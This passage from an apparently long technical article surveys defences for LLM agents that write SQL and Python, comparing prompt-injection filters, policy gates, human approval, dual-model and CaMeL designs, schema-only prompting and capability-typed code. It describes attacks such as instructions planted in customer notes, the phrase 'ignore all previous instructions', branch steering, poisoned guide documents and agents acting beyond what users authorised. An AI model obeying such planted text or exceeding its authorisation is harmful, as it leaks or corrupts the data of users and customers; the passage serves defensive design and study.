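| AgentDojo: success rate of the most successful attack | 42.5% | 35.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| InjecAgent: success rate of plain planted instructions | 34.4% | 33.8% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent: same, with "ignore all previous instructions" added | 38.6% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed when there was no attack | 81.4% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 79.4% |

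The two InjecAgent rows show the weakness of classifiers. Prompt Guard stopped nearly every attack that contained a notorious phrase, but almost none of the same attacks without it.

DataFilter's lead over PromptArmor is less certain. Shi and colleagues had released no code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor and changed the wording of its question. In Shi and colleagues' own test on AgentDojo, the best version of PromptArmor let no attack succeed and wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless data. It is also unclear how many tasks are lost by using Prompt Guard, since Liu calculated that it would stop only 2.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

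DataFilter adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task by its developers' estimate, so the manager would hardly notice it. It works poorly on very long requests, so the assistant should send it the manager's question without the standing instructions. The attacks in the table were all fixed in advance. When an attacker kept revising the text to get past DataFilter, 83% of attacks succeeded.

A filter on incoming text also can't help if someone has tampered with the model or altered its answer on the way back. In either case, the code can be hostile even when the customer notes are clean.

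### Fixed rules for actions

A *policy gate* is a message filter that refuses any action its fixed rules do not allow. At the wholesaler, the rules might limit queries to certain tables and email to a list of approved addresses. Like a sandbox, a gate works the same way whatever made the code hostile.

Gates do well on the standard tests. Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against written rules, cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

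*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gate that blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals in AgentDojo and would have allowed 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. It stopped over 99% of the attacks in banking and office work but only 66% in travel, where the attacker wanted a calendar event or a hotel review. Neither involves a suspicious destination, and the gate did not examine what the event or the review said. Five of the six legitimate tasks it would have refused involved inviting someone whose email address the agent had found on a web page.

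A strict list can also do more harm than good. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate that allowed payments only to known recipients. The two models in the test resisted the attack without the gate, so it prevented no successful attacks. But it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The test used only 20 combinations of task and attack, but any company that takes on new suppliers would have the same problem.

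The rules can also permit harmful actions. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policies into gates, reports a case in which the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request, which the written policy didn't forbid. The wholesaler's printing firm is on the approved list too, so the company would need further rules about which columns and how many rows the firm may receive.

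### What 48 blocked attacks can show

Many products mix fixed rules with a search for signs of attack. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It first extracts all text from the call's arguments, including deeply nested text. Then it compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as paths to password files or commands that delete tables. Finally, it applies the company's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

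Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test suite and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

Aegis's perfect score on 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. A filter that misses 6% of real attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 48 if they were a random sample. The developers instead assembled the suite from published techniques, the same kind of knowledge that goes into the filter's patterns. The result shows that Aegis detects the attacks it was designed to detect, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

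The false alarms are more informative for the wholesaler. All six were ordinary SQL queries containing the word OR, which also appears in many SQL injection attacks. A manager's question about customers "in the north or the north-east" could easily produce such a query. The 500 calls included file reads and other work, so an assistant that writes SQL all day might have a higher false-alarm rate. The company could switch off that pattern for the sales assistant, but the filter would then miss the attacks the pattern was meant to catch.

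### Judging meaning and enforcing rules

Microsoft (2025) divides its own defences into probabilistic and deterministic. A probabilistic filter, such as a classifier or DataFilter, assesses what a text means. It can detect an attack that nobody has written a rule for, but it can also make errors that are hard to predict. A deterministic filter applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same answer every time. A rule that stops the assistant from deleting a table will work whatever the notes field contains, but it won't prevent harm that its author didn't foresee. (Aegis's patterns are deterministic but only roughly approximate meaning, which causes the trouble with OR.) Microsoft recommends using both kinds.

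A model can judge actions as well as text. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a second model checks whether each risky action matches what the user asked for. This checker receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the web pages or files that the main model read, so instructions planted there can't sway it directly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees and let through 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

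An independent test gave worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three programming tools on deliberately incomplete requests. The tools' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Bigger models did not reliably do better, because 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the tools had read. Adding a sentence that stated the limits cut the approval rate for excessive actions to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

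This suggests the wholesaler should write down its rules even if a model will apply them. The instruction "Send the northern customers to the printer" leaves a checker to guess whether the list may include phone numbers.

### A hundred and twenty false alarms a day

A false alarm rate of 1.2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a large company's assistants make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are hostile, and suppose that a filter catches all 10 and wrongly stops 1.2% of the rest:

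- hostile calls stopped: 10
- harmless calls stopped: 9,990 × 0.012 ≈ 120
- share of alarms that are real: 10 ÷ 130 ≈ 8%

There would be about twelve false alarms for each real attack. At two minutes each, reviewing the 130 alarms would take more than four hours a day. The 1.2% estimate comes from only 500 test calls, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.6%, or between about 40 and 260 false alarms a day.

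*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in measured results. When 2% of the agent's runs were attacks, one detector with a respectable overall score raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, as in the example above, only one alert in 250 would be true, according to the paper's calculations.

Making a filter less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The gate in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* can give each request a risk score and refuse those above a limit. With a strict limit, it stopped 92% of hostile requests and 38% of legitimate ones. With the limit its developers chose, it stopped 75% and 5%. Anthropic reduces this trade-off by using two checks. The first is quick and sensitive, and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second is slower and examines only the flagged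 actions. It clears most of the false alarms, but also some of the dangerous actions that the first check caught.

Some alarms can go back to the model instead of to a person. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the model gets the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. The sales assistant's model could likewise replace OR with a list of regions, and the manager would still get the chart.

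### Asking a person

Microsoft calls a check with the user the last line of defence for risky actions. Commercial agents rely heavily on such checks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed several of these agents and found that the only alternative to repeated approval requests was often a model that decides for the user and gives them little control.

People become less careful as they approve more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a programming study, the company showed each of 1,053 hired testers one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. These figures come from a company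 making the case for its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own company's data may be more careful. But the decline over a session fits what other researchers have found, and it makes sense, since a person who has approved 50 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too.

People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which participants approved or refused each action of a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. But 7 of the 18 actions went beyond it, a far higher share than anyone would meet at work, and the session lasted only minutes. Yan also let some participants set rules in advance, which might have spared them the decisions. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then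 approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Generated code makes approval even harder, because a request usually shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run setup.py, a Python script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers against treating a long record of approvals as a sign of trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

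The wholesaler's manager can't be expected to read SQL or Python. The company would do better to let fixed rules approve or reject queries and to ask the manager only before data is sent outside. The request could show the recipient, the number of customers on the list and the first few rows. A manager who meant to send 300 northern customers to the printer has a fair chance of noticing that the list contains 4,000.

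## The case for showing the model the schema and not the data

A filter has to find a planted passage among thousands of ordinary customer notes. The wholesaler could avoid that search by not sending customer notes to the generator. To write a query, a model mainly needs the *schema*, the description of how the data is organised, including table names, column names and types. If the model writes its code from the schema alone, instructions hidden in a customer's record can't shape that code.

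This holds however cleverly the attacker words the instructions, and whether or not the supplier has trained the model to resist them. Such training is uneven. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked six data agents. Like the sales assistant, these agents answer questions from databases, but they also read what the database returns. One attack planted SQL in table cells and column comments. Against the open-source agent DB-GPT, it had some unauthorised effect in 24% of attempts when the agent used Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. Each figure is based on only 25 attempts, so the order of the models means little, but the attack worked on all four. Databricks' commercial agent resisted all 25 attempts, while 6 of 25 succeeded against Google's BigQuery agent.

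*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on AI agents that use databases, argues that prompt injection is a problem of where data flows. On this view, the rule to enforce is that no unsanitised data reaches the model's input.

### Two models and a controller

The programmer Simon Willison described an early version of the idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He wanted an assistant that could work with private email without obeying instructions in the emails. His design has two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them.

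Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
3. The controller does so, without showing the privileged model the text.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's input and stores the summary as $VAR2.
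6. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

The privileged model handles only the names of the two variables. A hostile email can spoil its own summary, but it can't make the assistant delete the inbox, because the only model that reads the email can't delete anything. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer in only one case, when the answer is a choice from a fixed list of categories and ordinary software has checked that it is on the list.

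Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and it fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The summary could also contain text meant to persuade the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

### Writing the whole program first

In Willison's example, the privileged model chooses the steps one at a time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design they call *code-then-execute*, in which the model writes the whole program before the system reads any untrusted data. The program can still call a quarantined model to interpret text.

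Their example is an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The model writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can put text into the calendar. That text might change what the email says, but it can't change the recipient or add a fourth step, because the program has already fixed both. The attacker can still influence the values the program handles, but not its *control flow*, meaning which operations it performs and in what order.

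*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that safe design patterns restrict agents to database queries that developers prepared in advance. That fairly describes the strictest pattern Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, in which the model only picks from a list of actions. It doesn't describe code-then-execute, where the model can write any query the schema supports.

### What CaMeL adds

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter calls a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.

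CaMeL also attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function written by the system's developers inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call. The plan might properly include sending an email, for instance, but the function can refuse if the address came from a stranger's message. (CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities. In most other work on security, a *capability* is a permission represented as a value in a program, without which the program can't perform a given action.)

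Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how much of the protection comes from fixing the plan and how much from checking values. They examined the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and 9 attacks. In 97 of these, the attack needs an operation that the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan first generally stops these attacks by itself. In the other 47, the plan already includes every operation the attack needs, so changing a value could be enough for it to succeed.

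Garby and colleagues then ran CaMeL with its checks on values switched off and on. With the checks off and the model MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks from the harder group. With the checks on, it blocked every attack in both groups but completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as before, because the restrictions made many of the tasks impossible.

Two attacks from the easier group also succeeded with the checks off, which Garby and colleagues had not expected. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The model wrote a program with a loop that could carry out any instruction in the file, with a branch for each tool. The program was complete before anything read the file, as the design requires, but it let whoever wrote the file choose the actions.

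CaMeL's labels can also miss information flows. The interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so if a program reveals a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, that variable keeps its old label and looks public. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, has the same flaw because it builds on the same interpreter.

### The sales assistant without sample rows

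Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent much like the sales assistant. It answers questions using SQL databases and writes Python to analyse and plot the results. They assume that an attacker may control the question or the contents of the database.

In the unprotected version, the model reads the results of each query and revises its code until it judges that the results answer the question. Text from the database could mislead the model in every round. In the protected version, no model reads anything that comes out of the database.

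For the wholesaler, the main change is in what the server sends. Along with the manager's question and the standing instructions, the model now receives something like this:

```
customers (id INTEGER, name TEXT, region TEXT, notes TEXT)
orders (customer_id INTEGER, order_date DATE, amount DECIMAL)
region is one of: North, South, East, West
```

The third line gives some of the information that the sample rows used to give. The company's staff choose the region names, so a customer can't hide anything in them.

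This is enough for the model to write the same query and chart script as before. The script refers to columns by name and works on whatever rows arrive. The server still runs both, and it never sends the rows back to the model.

The planted passage is still in the notes field, but the query for the northern customers doesn't read that field. Even if the manager asked for a table of customers with their notes, the passage would only reach a Python script, which would handle it as a string and not follow it as instructions. The customer can therefore no longer use the comments box to influence the code.

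The server has to follow this rule for later questions too. If the manager looks at the chart and asks, "Why is the third one so high?", a chat program would normally send the earlier results back to the model, including anything customers had written. To stay safe, the server would have to send only the earlier questions and code, and let the model write a new query.

### What the model can no longer see

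According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the main loss is that the model can't check whether the data it retrieved is enough to answer the question. Writing a single query and plotting its results still works.

A model that sees only the schema will miss things that would be obvious from a glance at the rows. If nobody has listed the regions for it, it might search for "north" when the database stores "North", and the manager will get an empty chart. If the same customer appears as both "Harbour Foods" and "Harbour Foods Ltd", the model can't detect the duplicate, and its code may rank the company's largest customer fourth and ninth instead of first.

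The server can give the model limited feedback without losing the protection. It could choose from a fixed list of replies, such as "no rows" or "unknown column", in line with Willison's exception for answers that software can check. It shouldn't forward the database's error messages, because these sometimes quote the value that caused the error, and a customer may have written that value.

Some questions can't be answered without interpreting text. If the manager asks which northern customers have complained about late deliveries, a model has to read the notes. The generated program could send each note to a quarantined model separately and accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this arrangement map-reduce. A hostile note can then change only the answer about itself. The worst its author could do is get the note counted as a complaint, which an ordinary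 complaint would also do.

### Sending a schema and getting back a template

*FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) applies the schema-only idea to written summaries. A bank's analyst might ask for the three accounts with the highest savings balances. Outside models receive the question and the schema, then produce an SQL query and a text template with gaps for the names and amounts. The bank's own computer runs the query and fills in the gaps.

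The query and template also work on any other table with the same schema. An analyst who wants the same summary for each of ten years needs to call the outside models only once, and the models take no longer for a table with a thousand rows than for one with a hundred.

FACTS makes up for some of the lost feedback with a panel of three models, which vote on each piece of work and explain their objections so that the main model can revise it. When people checked 200 of the summaries, 94% of the queries had retrieved the right facts and 98% of the templates had reported them faithfully, so Yuan and colleagues estimate that about 92% of the summaries were correct. The revisions help, since 83.2% of the queries ran without an error when one model wrote the query and template in a single attempt, compared with 100% for the full system.

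But part of that help comes from information that crosses the trust boundary. When a query fails, FACTS sends the error message to the panel. The prompt for the panel's last check also contains the finished summary, including any names and balances in it. This contradicts the paper's stated privacy model, in which outside models never receive query results. To keep that promise, a bank could drop the last check or give it to a local model.

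### Hiding the names as well

For some organisations, the schema itself is confidential. A column called "hiv_status" reveals what a hospital records about its patients, even if no patient's record leaves the building. Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSQL*, replace such names with symbols. Their example is a doctor who asks how many patients New York Hospital admitted with a positive HIV status:

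1. Small models on the hospital's own computers select the relevant tables and columns, and match words in the question to them. The word "admit", for instance, refers to the Admissions table.
2. A program replaces the matched words with symbols, so the question becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?" It also adds which column each value belongs to.
3. The outside model, GPT-4.1, writes a query using the same symbols.
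4. The hospital's program puts the real names back and runs the query.
5. A small local model reads the result and corrects the query if necessary.

The third step works because the structure of a query depends on how tables and columns relate to one another, and much less on what they are called. Names do help, however. Abedini and colleagues measured how much on 300 difficult questions from BIRD, a standard test of turning questions into SQL:

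| Method | What the outside model receives | Correct queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | The real names and values | 75.7% |
| MaskSQL, hiding only people, occupations and places | Most of the real names | 62.7% |
| MaskSQL, hiding everything it can | Symbols, and any words it failed to hide | 55.7% |
| Best method using only small local models | Nothing | 50.7% |

Full masking scores 20 percentage points lower than asking GPT-4.1 directly. It beats the best local method by 5 points, or 15 questions out of 300, which could be partly luck. The local model in both cases was Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small and now old. A company can run much better models today, so the comparison might have a different result.

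The masking is also incomplete. MaskSQL hid only 61% of the sensitive words in the questions, because the small local models missed the rest. When Abedini and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to guess the hidden words from their context, it recovered about a quarter of them. A hospital with a legal duty to keep this information from outsiders could hardly rely on this masking. The wholesaler has less to hide, since anyone would expect it to have tables of customers and orders.

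### Secret data and hostile data

Keeping data secret from the model's supplier is a different goal from keeping hostile data away from the model. Both involve sending the model less data, so a company that does one may mistakenly believe it has done the other.

Garby and colleagues give each value two independent labels, one for whether it is secret and one for whether it is untrusted. A customer's notes are both secret and untrusted, since they contain personal details and a stranger wrote them. The wholesaler's purchase prices get only the secret label, and a stranger's public web page gets only the untrusted one.

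MaskSQL is designed for secrecy, but in its last step a local model reads the query results and may rewrite the query in response. Any instructions a customer had planted in those rows would therefore reach a model that writes code. Running that model on the hospital's own hardware hides the rows from the supplier but does not prevent this attack. Willison's design has the opposite weakness, because an outside company that hosts both models receives the full text of every email, even though the privileged model never does.

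| Design | Does the supplier receive the data? | Does a model that writes code or chooses actions read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales assistant with sample rows | Yes | Yes |
| Two-model design, both models hosted outside | Yes | No |
| MaskSQL | Not the rows | Yes, the local model that makes corrections |
| Sales assistant with the schema only | No | No |

The last design achieves both aims because no model receives any rows, but for the same reason it can't answer questions that require reading the notes. If the wholesaler adds a quarantined model for those questions, it must either run that model locally or let the supplier read customer notes.

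### The code can still be hostile

Neither aim makes the returned code safe to run. Hiding the data, like filtering incoming text, doesn't help if someone has tampered with the model or altered its answer. A query that deletes the order table needs only the table's name, which the schema supplies.

A model that sees only the schema can still write a script that collects every customer's phone number and sends the list somewhere. Withholding the data stops customers from causing this through the comments box, but it doesn't limit what the script can do.

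Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore still run the Python in a sandbox, and rely mainly on the database's access rights to contain the SQL. (Some other systems, such as TACIT, let the model read the data and check the code it writes instead.)

### When the question is the attack

Hiding the data doesn't protect against a hostile question, because the model has to read the question. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot on a public website that turns visitors' questions into SQL. The chatbot's database login can read every table and run any kind of statement. A visitor with no database access can ask for something harmful in plain English, and the chatbot's software runs the resulting query.

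The main remedy is to give the assistant no more access than the person asking has. Many systems give it more. Wang and colleagues note in their study of data agents that an agent often connects through one shared account with broad permissions, so the database can't identify the person asking. If the wholesaler let customers look up their own orders, the assistant would have to run each customer's queries with permission to read only that customer's records.

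Even when permissions are correct, someone can uncover private data by combining the answers to several questions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tax database that reveals totals but no individual records. An attacker asks for the total tax from all regions, then for the total without the north, which has only one taxpayer. The difference is that person's tax. The model can write both queries from the schema alone. Such attacks succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the four open-source agents and in 12% on BigQuery.

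A question can also tie up the server. One of Wang and colleagues' requests led the agent LAMBDA to match every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and LAMBDA stopped responding for 30 minutes. A model that sees only the schema may write such a query by accident, because a schema doesn't normally include table sizes. A time limit on queries solves most of this problem.

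Even a trustworthy manager can introduce hostile text. Suppose a customer emails about missing deliveries, and the manager pastes the email into the assistant and asks, "Is this right?" Any instructions in the email then reach the generator directly as part of the question. Willison's design has the same weakness because it assumes everything the user types is safe. The assistant could offer a separate box for pasted text and send its contents only to a quarantined model, but managers would have to remember to use it.

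### Schemas that outsiders help to write

Strangers can write parts of a schema too. If the wholesaler imports a supplier's spreadsheet into its database, the column headings may become column names, and any descriptions may become column comments. The server would then send this text to the generator with every question.

Many systems also put data into what they call a schema. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), a recent system for turning questions into SQL, adds comments and up to six example values to each column, some of them sampled directly from the database. These additions help the model interpret unclear column names. One of the test databases has columns called A2, A3 and A4, and nobody could guess from those names that A3 holds a region. But sampling values from the wholesaler's notes field would send customers' text to the model again.

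*SIRIUS-SQL* cuts long example values to 40 characters, which leaves an attacker little room but may not prevent an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit for a programming assistant that needs outside documentation. A quarantined model would reduce the documentation to a strict format, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison, commenting on their paper in June 2025, doubted that even this was safe, because an inventive attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a single name.

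Wang and colleagues tested false information in comments, descriptions and analysts' notes. A typical attack tells the agent to calculate a figure incorrectly. These attacks succeeded in up to 40% of attempts on the open-source agents, 24% on Databricks and 8% on BigQuery. They often failed because the agents didn't look at those fields during ordinary work. An assistant that sends the column descriptions with every question would lose that accidental protection.

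Separate documents were more dangerous. Companies often give an agent a written guide explaining, for instance, how to calculate revenue. When Wang and colleagues planted a document that contradicted the database, the answer came within 10% of the attacker's figure in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. The agents had no rule for which source to prioritize and tended to follow the document.

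The wholesaler can avoid most of this by having its own staff write the table and column descriptions, and by listing example values only for columns that outsiders can't edit. This takes an afternoon for the wholesaler's two tables. A large company with thousands of tables would find it much harder and be tempted to generate the descriptions automatically from the data.

### The right steps with the wrong values

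Even when the program is fixed in advance, an attacker can still choose some of the values it handles. This hardly matters in a sales chart. For example, a customer could register under a rude company name, which would appear on the chart if they ordered enough.

Hiding the data from the model matters more when a value decides what happens next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to write a plan that covers everything that might appear there. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo.

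An attacker can target each branch in the plan. For example, the plan might contain a step that looks for a cookie notice on a web page and clicks on it. If an attacker designs an advertisement to look like a cookie notice, the quarantined model classifies it as one, the agent clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's website. The agent has followed its plan exactly. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that its multi-agent design permits it.

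The sales assistant would face the same problem if the manager asked it to email a discount to every northern customer whose notes mention a complaint. The model could write the program for this without seeing the notes, and no customer could add a step to it. But the notes would determine who gets the discount. If customers can edit their own contact details, they would also control where their emails are sent.

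CaMeL's labels can catch some of these cases, such as an email to an address that came from an untrusted source. They can't help when the user has asked the agent to act on untrusted information. Garby and colleagues built their own agent with similar protections and attacked it 1,296 times. Only two attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user asked the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. The attacker had swapped in a false bill. To detect it, the agent would have had to recognize that its contents were suspicious, because the labels record only where text came from and both bills came from the same file.

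The wholesaler can reduce this risk by deciding which values may come from customers' records. The name on a chart may come from them, but the address that receives a list of customers should come from the manager or from an address list the company maintains. When the manager asks the assistant to send the list of northern customers to the printer, the program should look up the printer's address in the company's list.

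## The case for running only code that a checker accepts

The generator writes the program that looks up the printer's address, so if someone has tampered with the generator, it can put in a different address. Supporters of checking would accept programs from any model, however hostile, but restrict the language the model may write them in. The executor would run a program only after a checker had established that it can't do anything forbidden.

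A pocket calculator is the simplest example. It can safely accept any formula, because no formula can delete a file. Python code can't be accepted as safely, as NVIDIA's red team showed by repeatedly getting past PandasAI's code cleaning. The sales assistant needs a language between the two, in which a program can add up orders and draw a chart but can't send the customer list to a stranger.

### Checking a program's structure

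Before Python runs a program, it turns the text into a syntax tree, which records the program's structure, such as which line defines a function and which calls `print`. A checker can inspect the tree and reject programs that contain unwanted parts. This is more reliable than searching the text, where the same word might be a command or part of a comment.

Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, describe a tool for biologists that uses such a check. A language model writes short Python functions that measure something about a stretch of DNA or RNA, such as how much of it consists of the letters G and C. The model's input includes rows from the user's data file, so a malicious file could lead the model to write harmful code. SeqMaestro has three safeguards:

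- It inspects the syntax tree. The code may import packages only from a short list, and it may not mention functions that open files or run text as code, or use the special names that lead into Python's internal workings.
- It runs the code with few built-in functions and a restricted import command.
- It compiles the tree it has inspected instead of reading the text again, so the code that runs is exactly the code that passed the check.

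Saveliev and colleagues say that these safeguards make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that stopping a determined adversary requires running the code in an isolated process. They are right to be cautious, even though their functions are unusually simple. Each takes a sequence and returns a value, so it has no reason to use files or the network. A chart script, by contrast, needs a large charting library, which gives an attacker many more ways to attack.

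### Running one statement at a time

STELP, developed at the US bank Capital One (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, *STELP*, 2026), goes further. The company using it lists the parts of Python, functions and packages that a program may use, and STELP refuses everything else. STELP then works through the program's syntax tree itself, executing one statement at a time. It can set a time limit for each call to an outside tool, retry calls that fail, and send calls through a separate service.

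To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues took 164 short programs from HumanEval, a standard set of programming puzzles, and had a language model insert faults into them. Human reviewers removed the failed attempts, which left 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the safe programs correctly. Meta's Code Shield, which looks for known insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

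The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Shinde and colleagues built the list of permissions around the same 164 safe programs, allowing only what those programs needed. Puzzle solutions need very little, so most inserted faults used a function or package that wasn't on the list. The sales assistant would need a longer list, including the database and perhaps email, and a harmful script could use the same functions as a harmless one.

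Because STELP runs one statement at a time, it may also catch a problem too late. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks something up on Wikipedia, adds the result to a database and then tries to open a network connection, which is forbidden. STELP stops the program there, but the lookup and the database write have already run.

When STELP rejects a program, a second language model explains the problem to the generator. With this help, the generator repaired 90.2% of the programs in under two retries. STELP's own checks typically added 0.19 milliseconds, although one program took 520 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python.

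### Permissions in the type of a value

A list of allowed functions can't express a rule such as "the script may read customer records and may send messages, but may not put the records in the messages". *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), a system developed at EPFL in Lausanne that can enforce such rules. The model writes its programs in Scala, a language Odersky designed.

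Scala gives every value a type, such as text or whole number. Before a program runs, the compiler translates it into a form the machine can execute and checks that the types fit together. If the program multiplies a customer's name by a date, the compiler rejects it.

TACIT uses an experimental extension of this system called capture checking, which also tracks capabilities. To write to a file, for instance, a program needs a capability, a value that stands for access to that file. With capture checking, a function's type lists the capabilities it can use. Here is a function that writes a piece of text to a file called `f`, followed by its type:

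```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
String ->{f} Unit
```

The type means that the function takes text (`String`), may use the capability `f`, and returns nothing of interest (`Unit`). A function with no capabilities in its type is called *pure*. It can compute a result from its input, but it can't write to a file, contact another machine or print anything.

Capabilities also expire. When a program requests access to a folder, it receives a capability that works only inside one marked block of code. If the program returns a function that would use the capability after the block ends, the function's type shows this and the compiler rejects the program. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, a model tried to return a list of file handles from such a block and got an error message.

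Ordinary Scala has ways around its own type system. A program can tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type, or look up parts of itself by name while running. Programmers sometimes need these features, but hostile code could use them to hide a capability. Scala's *Safe Mode* is a restricted version of the language that leaves them out, meant for code that nobody has reviewed, including code written by AI agents. In March 2026, however, the project's own page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, stated that the software did not yet use the official safe mode. It searched the code for forbidden patterns instead, which is closer to the kind of cleaning that failed for PandasAI.

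### A wrapper for classified data

TACIT puts sensitive data in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can't take the data out. It can only pass a function to a command called `map`, which accepts only pure functions. `map` applies the function to the data and puts the result in a new wrapper.

Suppose the wholesaler's server provides its orders in such a wrapper, under the name `orders`. The compiler would accept the first of these lines and reject the second:

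```
orders.map(list => list.map(o => o.amount).sum)
orders.map(list => println(list))
```

The first line adds up the amounts. The function inside the outer brackets uses only the list it receives, so it is pure. The total comes back in its own wrapper.

The second line would print the orders. In TACIT, printing requires a capability, because printed text goes back to the hosted model. The compiler detects that the function uses this capability, but `map` requires a pure function, so the compiler rejects the program before it can run. This check doesn't depend on why the model wrote the line. When a model in the tests tried to print a GitHub password the same way, the compiler reported that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", where the empty braces stand for a pure function.

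A hostile model might try to get around this by writing code that requests new file access inside the brackets. That also fails, because the command that grants file access itself requires a capability.

A sandbox can't enforce this distinction. If its rules let a program read a private file and send text to the hosted model, the program can send the file's contents to the model without breaking them. CaMeL can track data with its labels, but a program can get a secret past them by leaving a variable unchanged. TACIT prevents this because a function inside `map` can't change any variable outside it, so no outside variable can depend on the secret.

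### A local model and two outputs

Pure functions can't do work that requires understanding text, such as summarising a customer's complaint, so TACIT provides a second language model that runs on the company's own hardware. A program can send this model classified text, and the answer comes back in a wrapper. This is a version of Willison's two-model design in which the compiler, rather than the programmer, makes sure that the private text never reaches the model in charge.

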